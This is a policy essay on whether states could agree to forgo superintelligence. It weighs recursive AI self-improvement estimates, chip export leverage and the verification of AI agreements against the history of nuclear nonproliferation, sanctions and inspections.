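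Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, which adds 0.065 points of ability. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, research effort grows by about 1 per cent, which in time improves algorithms by another 1 per cent. Each improvement then leads to another of about the same size. If each point raises research effort by only 9 per cent, the second improvement is about 0.6 per cent and the third is even smaller, so the effect fades.

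The present estimate is a gain of 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when researchers could not show that AI made engineers any faster. If Claude now makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff say, their speed has risen by 9 per cent per point, because the sixteenth root of four is about 1.09. According to the paper, a fourfold gain is very likely too high. The twofold gain at the top of METR's survey would give about 4 per cent. AI would have had to make research roughly nine times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

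The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is somewhat reassuring, but less than it looks, because the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent, above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve run from 1.5 times to 10 times a year. If the highest is right and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent, below the present estimate. OpenAI's 100-fold figure implies a higher threshold, because if companies are spending much more on research than the calculation assumes, they are getting less back for each unit of effort.

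The pace of progress might also not show whether a company had passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. A company could cross the threshold before anyone saw progress speed up, and progress could be fast for other reasons while the number was still below 1. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's score was higher than the trend since late 2024 would have predicted. AI's help with AI research might be the reason, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is "just one data point".

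Several things could stop an acceleration after it began. Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs. Ten thousand AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for chips. The easy discoveries may also run out, or the models may run short of good data. In an August 2025 survey, the median probability given to a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among people with a strong record of prediction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In May 2026 he gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

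### When a constant lag becomes a growing lead

Even if AI research does accelerate, a rival's research may be accelerating too. If the follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, seven months later, it will stay seven months behind however fast both of them go. But the value of that seven-month lead will change.

If the amount of research each side's AI can do in a day doubles every year, a leader seven months ahead can do about one and a half times as much as the follower. If it doubles every two months, a leader with the same head start can do about 11 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that developers with a small difference in skill could end up with very different amounts of power.

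A decisive lead therefore requires progress fast enough for the leader's existing head start to amount to a large difference in ability, and the leader has to act before progress slows again. The head start itself doesn't have to grow, though Good's argument might suggest that it does. Meanwhile, the follower might shorten the gap by copying published models, while the leader might lengthen it by keeping its best systems secret and using its larger stock of chips. Present evidence doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

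Acceleration may also be limited to some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to speed up first in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and that messier fields could lag. A country could then be years ahead in cyberattacks while its factories and armies improved at the usual pace. That would be a serious advantage, but like the American bombs of 1948, it might not be enough to subdue a large rival.

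### Whether AI pays those who use it

Vinge argued that nobody can safely give up the gains from automation, which is plausible only if those who adopt it gain something. So far the evidence of gains at ordinary companies is modest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. These are their own impressions, and they may not notice a small gain.

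Individual workers report much larger gains, but they can be wrong about their own speed. A 2025 METR experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Later models are far better. Mantell and Stewart describe a more recent test in which Epoch gave six of these models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. Epoch's researchers concluded that AI could "not yet" automate those jobs.

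Revenue at the companies that build the models has roughly tripled each year, although outside investors still pay for most of their spending. Much of the benefit goes to their customers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would want for giving up chatbots, and estimated that the value to users was well above the companies' revenue.

Competition drives prices down, which passes more of the benefit on to customers. Anthropic charged a fifth less for Fable 5.2 than for the weaker model it replaced, according to TecAdmin. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology.

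A company can be unable to stop even when the gains are this small. If its customers can switch to a better or cheaper model within weeks, it may have to keep improving its own just to keep its current revenue. So the pressure Vinge described is real for AI developers. It is much less clearly real for everyone else, since by the executives' account, a firm that declined to adopt AI over the past three years would usually have lost little.

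A survey of firms doesn't measure military value, and armies may care about abilities that have no commercial use. Officials who believe the gains are about to arrive will also resist giving them up, whatever the last three years have shown.

### Ding's case for spreading technology over inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology than on whether it is first to develop one. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, can improve work in many parts of the economy. Ding disputes the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting monopoly profits while its lead lasts.

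Ding's main cases come from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, which on the usual view should have made it the leading economic power. But the United States pulled ahead, which Ding attributes partly to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries. German science was often better, but American colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use the new methods. A century later Japan did very well in consumer electronics and computer chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan never caught up. These changes took decades, so a country that had not invented a technology still had plenty of time to benefit from it.

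The record of AI since 2023 fits this fairly well. Inventors keep their lead for weeks or months, and most of the value goes to users. Few firms have worked out how to benefit yet. If Ding is right, the countries whose firms do so first will gain more than the country with the best model.

His argument also weakens McGinnis's premise that the benefits of AI tempt every party to defect. If most of the benefit comes from using AI well, a country could accept a ceiling on new frontier models and still compete by using its existing models more widely. It would lose something under the ceiling, since better models are often easier to use, but much less than it would by giving up AI.

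Ding's theory is about economic power over decades, but a state can lose a war much faster. The bomb changed the balance of power without spreading through the American economy. The theory best fits the many small advantages that Vinge described, and it can't rule out a sudden military advantage from a single system.

Those who expect self-improving AI also reply that it might avoid the delays in Ding's cases, where a new technology spread slowly because people had to learn to use it and businesses had to reorganise around it. An AI system that could do an engineer's work might supply the skills whose shortage slowed earlier technologies, and AI is supposed to transform work first at the companies that build it. If Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can improve their successors, those companies need not wait for hospitals and factories to adopt anything.

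Earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves. Machine tools, which are central to Ding's account of the United States, were used to make better machine tools, but no country's economy pulled ever further ahead of the rest as a result. Cunningham and colleagues accept that most technologies have such feedback loops, so the argument depends on the loop in AI being much stronger. Their central estimate is that it is not yet strong enough.

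The loop may also depend on the wider economy. AI companies need enormous sums for chips and power, and investors will provide them only while they expect the rest of the world to buy the product. If the companies have to keep selling AI to everyone else to pay for the next model, Ding's slow process limits how fast the loop can run. Local opposition can also slow it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that such opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

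Better data would help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues found almost nothing on how much of AI companies' research budgets goes to running AI models, which is one of the main figures needed to estimate the strength of the loop. The companies have this figure in their accounts, but a rival government or an inspector would have to judge how close a competitor was to a decisive lead without it.

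## Can hold-out states be brought to give up a dangerous technology?

However much a state gains by being first, an agreement to hold back will fail if the states that want the technology refuse to go without it. McGinnis thought it "difficult if not impossible" to persuade what he called rogue nations to relinquish nuclear arms, citing Iran and North Korea. Both were in the news in 2010 because pressure on them was failing. A fair test of his premise also has to include states such as South Korea and Taiwan, which had given way to pressure decades earlier and so were not in the news.

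### How many states started, and how many stopped

In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), the political scientist Philipp Bleek counted 31 countries that had explored building nuclear weapons. Seventeen of them launched a weapons program, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

| Furthest stage reached | Countries | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| Explored the idea but launched no program | 14 | None has the bomb |
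| Launched a program but acquired no deliverable weapon | 7 | No evidence that any has the bomb |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | Nine still have them, and South Africa gave them up |

About two-thirds of the countries that considered building a nuclear bomb never built one, but only one of the ten that did gave it up. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. These figures don't measure how often persuasion works, because some governments lost interest without much pressure.

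Researchers disagree about where to draw the lines between stages. Singh and Way's earlier *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), which used similar stages, counted a country as pursuing the bomb once it did something fairly definite, such as taking a cabinet-level decision to build one or developing technology with no other use. Sweden is hard to place because its scientists did years of weapons research, officially for defence against nuclear attack, while the government put off deciding whether to build a bomb. India exploded a device in 1974 but had no weapon that an aircraft could deliver until more than a decade later. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped organised weapons work in 2003, but the country kept enriching uranium, which some researchers would count as pursuit.

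These disputes mostly affect dates and which cases belong in the first or second row of the table. They hardly affect the last row, which has few cases and better evidence. According to Asterisk, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons since India's test, although the CIA had judged that ten more countries had both the potential and the incentive to do so.

### Why sanctions look worse than they are

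Sanctions have a poor reputation as a way to stop nuclear programs. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this reputation comes from looking only at countries that were sanctioned. A government that depends on American trade, aid or protection, and expects to lose them if it pursues nuclear weapons, will usually not start a program, so it is never sanctioned. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, and sanctions on them tend to fail.

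Suppose 20 governments are tempted to build the bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. If the threat of sanctions stops those 15 and the other five carry on, an observer will see sanctions fail in all five cases where they are imposed, even though the threat stopped three-quarters of the governments that were tempted.

The threat of sanctions can deter a weapons program only if governments believe it. Nicholas Miller dates that belief to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring the United States to cut off aid to countries that traded in certain nuclear technologies without adequate safeguards. He tested the argument on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, using his own record of American nonproliferation sanctions. After the laws passed, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start a weapons program, but sanctions did not stop programs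 already under way.

He also examined South Korea and Taiwan, which both started before the threat was well established. South Korea planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have let it extract plutonium. The United States warned that the purchase would endanger American support, including finance for power reactors, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. Taiwan gave in more than once but resumed work each time. It stopped for good in 1988, after one of its nuclear scientists, who had been informing the CIA, defected with evidence.

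Nobody can observe a program that a government decided not to start, so the case for deterrence rests on statistical comparison. Other barriers also rose in the 1970s, including controls by nuclear suppliers and wider membership of the NPT. But a general rise in obstacles would not explain why dependent countries gave way while others didn't, and Nicholas Miller's argument does.

Threats against a hold-out state can fail when the country making them has a higher priority, as the United States did with Pakistan. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb, according to Asterisk. The United States cut off aid in 1979 but restored it in 1981, when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Pakistan kept the aid and continued its program.

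### Allies, rewards and bombing

Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that West Germany was stopped from getting nuclear weapons by the threat that American forces would leave if it went ahead. West German leaders wanted their own weapons and kept doubting that the United States would really defend them. Many other accounts of nonproliferation hold that American protection made allies feel safe enough to go without the bomb.

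Gerzhoy thinks such threats succeed under two conditions. The ally has to depend on its protector militarily, and it has to believe the protector will stay if the ally complies. If the ally expects to lose its protection anyway, it has a strong reason to build a bomb before the troops leave. A protector therefore weakens its threat if it talks carelessly about leaving.

In *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), Rupal Mehta argues that rewards such as economic aid, civil nuclear cooperation and security assistance can persuade a state to give up a nuclear weapons program, especially when backed by the possibility of military force. A reward gives leaders something to show at home for abandoning an expensive project, which a threat alone cannot do. But it may also encourage other governments to start weapons programs in the hope of being rewarded for stopping.

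The remaining option is to use force. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely if the two states had already fought each other, if the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. Negotiated reversal is also hardest under these conditions, so states tend to bomb countries that have already resisted pressure to give up their programs.

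Bombing can increase a government's desire for the weapon even as it destroys equipment. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor set off a secret weapons program where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program.

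### Three governments that gave something up

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Its white minority government had feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. In December 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, and the Soviet Union was already retreating from the region. F. W. de Klerk became president the following year and ordered an end to the program, partly to bring his country out of diplomatic isolation. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 and publicly disclosed its former arsenal two years later.

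Foreign pressure contributed to that isolation, but no foreign government paid or forced South Africa to give up its weapons. De Klerk's government did so when the weapons no longer served a purpose. Some observers suspect it also wanted to keep them from the black majority government likely to follow. This combination of motives is unusual, and an outside power would find it hard to reproduce any of them.

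Ukraine inherited about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads when it became independent in 1991, but Russia kept control of the launch codes. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American aid and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

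The memorandum did not oblige the United States or Britain to fight for Ukraine. It required them only to seek help from the United Nations Security Council if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and Russia has a veto there. Ukraine had asked for stronger guarantees but did not get them.

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it was far from making a weapon. After years of sanctions over terrorism, it wanted to restore its trade. Secret talks with Britain and the United States began in March 2003. That October the two governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi announced that he would give up the program.

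Libya's decision to give up its nuclear weapons programme followed sanctions, the American invasion of Iraq and the offer of normal relations, and writers have argued about which mattered most. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), gave much of the credit to the combination. They also thought it important that the United States demanded changes to Libya's policies without insisting on Gaddafi's removal. In 2011 NATO aircraft intervened against him during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October.

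### North Korea

A reward restrained North Korea for eight years. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

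Every way of pressuring North Korea to give up nuclear weapons had a weakness. The country hardly traded with the United States, so American sanctions could do little harm, and China, its main trading partner, feared its collapse more than its bomb. No superpower ally was both able and willing to threaten to abandon it. The American government considered bombing its reactor site in 1994, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in retaliation.

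The sanctions on North Korea now depend on governments that have less interest in enforcing them. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored them. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that diplomats dropped a paragraph about North Korea's weapons from the conference's draft conclusions, apparently because Russia objected. North Korea, whose laws now describe its nuclear status as irreversible, is the best single case for McGinnis's premise.

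### Iran after the bombing

Iran has faced sanctions, offers and two bombing campaigns. A 2015 agreement limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms at that level, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb, so its director general, Rafael Grossi, has spoken of up to ten bombs.

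Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. They attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has let inspectors into only the Bushehr power station since June 2025. Inspectors had previously visited Iranian sites almost daily. They cannot say where the enriched uranium is, or exactly where to find a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they had arranged to visit on the day the first attack began.

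Diplomacy has achieved little since. In June 2026 Grossi expected inspections to resume under an interim American-Iranian memorandum (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). They did not, and in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). In November Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack.

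Iran now treats inspectors as possible scouts for the next attack. The Business Times points out that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* quotes a deputy foreign minister who suspected that requests to see the damaged sites were meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not he believed it, bombing sites that inspectors have visited gives any government a reason to keep inspectors out.

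The attacks set the program back. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. But the outside world no longer knows how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. The bombing may have delayed an Iranian weapon for years if the uranium is still buried near Isfahan, but the delay could be short if Iran has moved it to a small hidden plant.

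American economic pressure on Iran has been severe. By early December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and its Treasury claimed to have halted the country's oil trade after 100 days of a new sanctions campaign, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January, Says 'Don't Feel Sorry'*. President Trump said he would wait until the new year to decide what to do next. Nicholas Miller's argument implies that we should expect little from this pressure, because Iran broke with the United States in 1979 and had already suffered many of the consequences of defying it.

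Some Iranian politicians and clerics now want to leave the NPT. According to Tehran Times' *Assembly of Experts calls revision of Iran's defense doctrine an inevitable necessity*, the Assembly, the 88 clerics who choose the supreme leader, said on 12 November that examining withdrawal and building the "necessary deterrence capabilities" had become unavoidable. Khamenei issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons in 2003, according to ABC Color's *Importante cuerpo político y religioso iraní pide revisión de la doctrina nuclear* (2026). Members of parliament have drafted bills to withdraw but are waiting for the state's leadership to decide, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Gulf News found no verified evidence that Iran had used the absence of inspectors to move towards a bomb.

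McGinnis could cite all this as confirmation, but Iran still has no known nuclear weapon 16 years after he wrote, and it accepted real limits for several of those years. The 2015 agreement broke down when the United States left it, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. McGinnis had described a different failure, in which a hold-out state simply refuses.

### What other governments learned from Libya and Ukraine

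In March 2011, as NATO bombed Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of better relations to disarm Libya before attacking it. The same month, Khamenei mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West. Since 2014, many commentators have drawn the same lesson from Ukraine, that a state which gives up nuclear weapons invites attack.

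Libya's fate cannot explain much of what North Korea did, because North Korea had already tested bombs in 2006 and 2009, before Gaddafi fell. The statement gave it a respectable reason for keeping weapons it had no intention of giving up. Iran accepted the 2015 limits four years after Gaddafi's death, so Khamenei's view of Libya did not stop him from making a deal, but it may have made him insist on keeping Iran's centrifuges. No country has built its first bomb since Russia seized Crimea.

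Neither Libya's history nor Ukraine's shows that keeping its nuclear program would have saved it. Gaddafi had no bomb, and trying to build one could well have brought more sanctions or an earlier attack. Ukraine would have had to gain control of weapons designed to be controlled from Moscow and then maintain them, against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent anyway, because Russia might try to reconquer it. Russia's invasion makes his fear look sound, but it doesn't show that Ukraine could have kept a working arsenal.

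The evidence better supports a narrower lesson, that promises made in exchange for disarmament may not last. Russia broke its promise to Ukraine outright. NATO governments had not promised to protect Gaddafi from a rebellion, but other rulers could still see that the good relations he gained by disarming had lasted less than eight years. Iran, as a party to the 2015 agreement, learned much the same lesson more directly when the United States withdrew.

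Governments may draw a stronger lesson from Iran than from either. The United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, and did not bomb North Korea, which did. But the United States did not bomb North Korea before 2006 either, when artillery and the risk of a war with China already protected the country. A government could equally conclude that the dangerous course is to approach the bomb slowly, in view of enemies who have promised to stop it. Most non-nuclear states have never come close to building a bomb, and nobody has attacked them over nuclear weapons.

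### The nuclear treaties in 2026

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 failed mainly over Iran. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted the final document include a statement that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had been dropped from an earlier draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the conference president then proposed a more limited agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

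The parties remain bound by the treaty even if they fail to agree on a document. They will not hold another review until 2031. If Iran left before then, it would be the second state to announce its withdrawal, after North Korea, and the first to do so after two of its nuclear-armed enemies had bombed it.

The recognised nuclear powers did little to strengthen the case for staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The final draft asked them only for "constructive dialogue". Russia offered to keep to New START's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads for a year after that treaty expired, and at the conference both Russia and China regretted that the United States had not negotiated a successor. The United States wanted talks that included China, but China's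 delegate called that an attempt to shift responsibility onto others and said his country was not interested.

Governments without nuclear weapons have complained for decades about the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm, but few have responded by building weapons of their own. That refusal therefore seems to be a weak cause of proliferation. It does more damage to enforcement, since a government asked to enforce sanctions on Iran or North Korea can reasonably ask what the nuclear powers have done to meet their own commitment to disarm.

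### Chips as leverage

Advanced chips give the United States and its partners leverage like that of nuclear suppliers, because most countries would have to buy the chips abroad or rent time on them from a foreign company to train a frontier model. By Nicholas Miller's reasoning, these are the countries that a threat of sanctions can deter, if it comes before they commit themselves.

The United Arab Emirates has already responded to this kind of pressure. Its leading AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment that worried American officials, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. G42 was choosing between suppliers, which is much easier than giving up AI. But the bargain has the same form as an American nuclear cooperation agreement, in which a country gets civil nuclear technology in return for accepting conditions on its use.

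Chips give a supplier less leverage than reactor fuel in some respects. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while a chip, once sold, keeps working for years without the seller's help. Cutting off supply therefore mainly stops a country from expanding and modernising its computing capacity. If the country rents computing power instead, the owner can end access immediately. A supplier that wanted lasting influence would rent out computing power and sell as few chips as possible, and buyers who understood this would want to own their machines.

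Better algorithms also make chip controls less effective over time. If Toner is right about falling costs, the controls could give the United States lasting influence over who builds the most advanced systems, but its influence over who can build any particular system would be temporary.

The threat also has to be believable. In April 2025 the American government stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it said it would allow them again. A buyer could conclude from this that restrictions are negotiable, much as Pakistan found in 1981. Commercial interest makes the problem worse for chips than for reactors, because the companies that lose sales are among the most valuable in the world.

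Imposing sanctions can also reduce the leverage they depend on. China had started building advanced AI long before the United States restricted its chip supply in October 2022. Sanctions on an existing program seldom persuade a government to stop, and these gave China's leaders another reason to fund a domestic chip industry. The controls may still be worthwhile to slow China down, but as a way to persuade it to give up advanced AI, they resemble the kind of sanctions that failed in Nicholas Miller's study.

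### The two states nobody can treat as weak

The United States and China matter most to any AI agreement, and none of the four levers works on them as it worked on South Korea or West Germany. Neither depends on a stronger ally that could threaten to leave. A reward large enough to interest either government would have to come from the other. Both have nuclear weapons, so attacking their AI projects would carry the risks that critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction describe.

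The United States and China each have some economic power over the other. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that many electronic and military products need, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exporting them. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend some of their newest trade restrictions. They bargained as equals, and neither came close to making the other abandon an important technology.

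We can learn little about the two leaders in AI from statistics on nuclear reversal. The countries that gave way to outside pressure were all weaker than those pressing them. None of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states has given up its arsenal. If China or the United States decides it wants superintelligence, that country will be a much more serious hold-out than North Korea, because it has the chips and engineers needed to build it.

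Great powers have sometimes agreed to give up weapons. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, including all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both accepted inspectors on their territory. This is better evidence than South Africa's case that a powerful state can give up weapons it already has. But each side kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could reach the same targets, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

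South Africa's decision may still be relevant to the two leaders, China and the United States. Its government ended its program because it no longer thought the bomb was useful. If the Chinese or American government came to believe MIRI's account of superintelligence, it could reach a similar conclusion about its own program. Better evidence about the danger would matter much more to that decision than foreign pressure, such as a threat to withhold chips.

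### Never starting and giving up

A government can give up a technology more easily before it starts a program, because fewer people have a stake in it. Once it has laboratories, a budget and a military plan that depends on the result, the scientists and officers involved will defend them. A state that already has the weapon must also accept becoming weaker. The nuclear record fits this pattern. Most of the successes came before a country had a bomb, and only South Africa has dismantled weapons it built itself.

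Whether giving up AI resembles nuclear disarmament depends on what an agreement asks governments to give up. No state has superintelligence, so an agreement not to build it would not require any state to surrender an existing one. In this respect, it resembles stopping a weapons program before the first bomb, which governments have done several times. McGinnis's comparison with disarmament makes getting states to forgo superintelligence look harder than it is.

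But the United States and China are well past merely considering the idea. They have frontier companies, huge data centres and armed forces that want the results. The closest nuclear cases are the seven countries that started a program and did not finish it, including Libya, which had centrifuges still in their crates, and Iraq, which lost a war. A treaty that also required the leading companies to withdraw their present models would be closer to disarmament, because customers and armies already rely on those models.

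Most other countries could still join an agreement before they start frontier AI projects. A government that has no such project and needs imported chips is in roughly the same position as the countries that American threats deterred from pursuing nuclear weapons after the late 1970s. Its leaders could accept a limit without shutting anything down. If negotiators wait until it has built its own data centres and trained its own models, they will be asking it to give up something it already has, and they will have less to threaten it with.

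## Can cheating be detected?

Sanctions and threats do little against a violation nobody knows about. McGinnis's fourth premise was that cheating on an AI ban would be harder to detect than cheating on a nuclear ban, and he doubted that anyone could verify even a nuclear ban. But inspectors had verified one country's nuclear disarmament 17 years before he wrote, though they had also missed a very large weapons program in another country.

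### How nuclear inspection works

Much of nuclear inspection is bookkeeping. A plant's operator takes the amount of uranium or plutonium on site at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the amount on site at the end. Inspectors check the figures with their own measurements. A gap may mean somebody has diverted material, or only that the measurements were imprecise. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kilograms a year, so an error of 1 per cent would leave ten bombs' worth in doubt. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved material or opened a container between visits.

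Bookkeeping covers only the sites a government has declared. To find others, analysts search satellite photographs for construction, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the dust to laboratories, where a speck of uranium too small to see can reveal how far a plant has enriched it. In 1992, samples from North Korea's Yongbyon site helped show that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

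In South Africa these methods worked well, largely because the government wanted inspectors to believe it. By the time President de Klerk disclosed the former arsenal in March 1993, officials had dismantled the bombs and destroyed the design documents. Inspectors used old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium the country could have produced, then compared that with what it still had. The figures did not match at first, and the inspectors spent months on records and interviews before they were satisfied. They also visited the former weapons buildings and watched workers seal the shafts dug for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert.

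Iraq belonged to the NPT too, and before 1991 inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found nothing wrong. Scientists were working secretly in other buildings on the site that Iraq had not opened to inspection. Elsewhere Iraq was building plants to enrich uranium with giant magnets, a method from the wartime Manhattan Project that foreign analysts considered obsolete. Intelligence agencies did little better than the inspectors. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began in January 1991, and inspectors later found more than 20.

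Those later inspectors had much wider powers because Iraq had lost a war. The IAEA afterwards gained more access to undeclared sites and began to take dust samples routinely. The opposite mistake followed in 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that no longer existed. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains why both errors are easy to make. A government can prove that it has something by displaying it, but proving that it has nothing hidden takes a great deal of evidence and still leaves some doubt.

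### What inspectors learn besides the answer

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off in monitoring. A state must reveal enough to convince its rivals that it is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. Often no level of access meets both conditions, so states keep arming even though they would all save money if they stopped.

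Iraq after 1991 is one of the cases Harack and colleagues discuss. According to research they cite, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the security services that kept him in power. His fear was reasonable, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. His obstruction also helped persuade foreign governments that he still had weapons.

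The trade-off disappears if a rival's spies and satellites have already seen everything an inspector would see. Harack and colleagues think this helped make the early twentieth-century naval treaties and some Cold War nuclear agreements workable.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two features of a technology that make the problem worse. If outsiders can't easily distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, inspectors need closer access to find a violation. If it is deeply integrated into the rest of the economy, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article for the national-security site War on the Rocks, summarises Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missile silos with biotechnology and places the largest AI computing clusters uneasily between the two. The table adds enriched uranium and finished AI models to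 Daley's comparison.

| Technology | Can inspectors recognise a violation? | What else might they learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Usually, even from a satellite | Little that satellites have not shown |
| Enriched uranium | Yes, by measuring it | Some commercial and military secrets |
| Large AI cluster | They can find it, but not easily tell what it is computing | Commercial methods, and perhaps intelligence or military work |
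| Biotechnology | Rarely, since one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon | Trade secrets across a civil industry |
| Finished AI model | Rarely, since the same weights serve both purposes | The business of whoever is using it |

An agreement on training is therefore easier to verify than one on use. Dodge and Hochberg's example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign belongs in the bottom row.

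### Four ways to cheat

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND that had not yet gone through peer review, divide the job of verification into four questions:

1. Are the owners of large clusters telling the truth about what they ran on them?
2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Are the known clusters also doing something undeclared?
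4. Does anybody have a hidden cluster?

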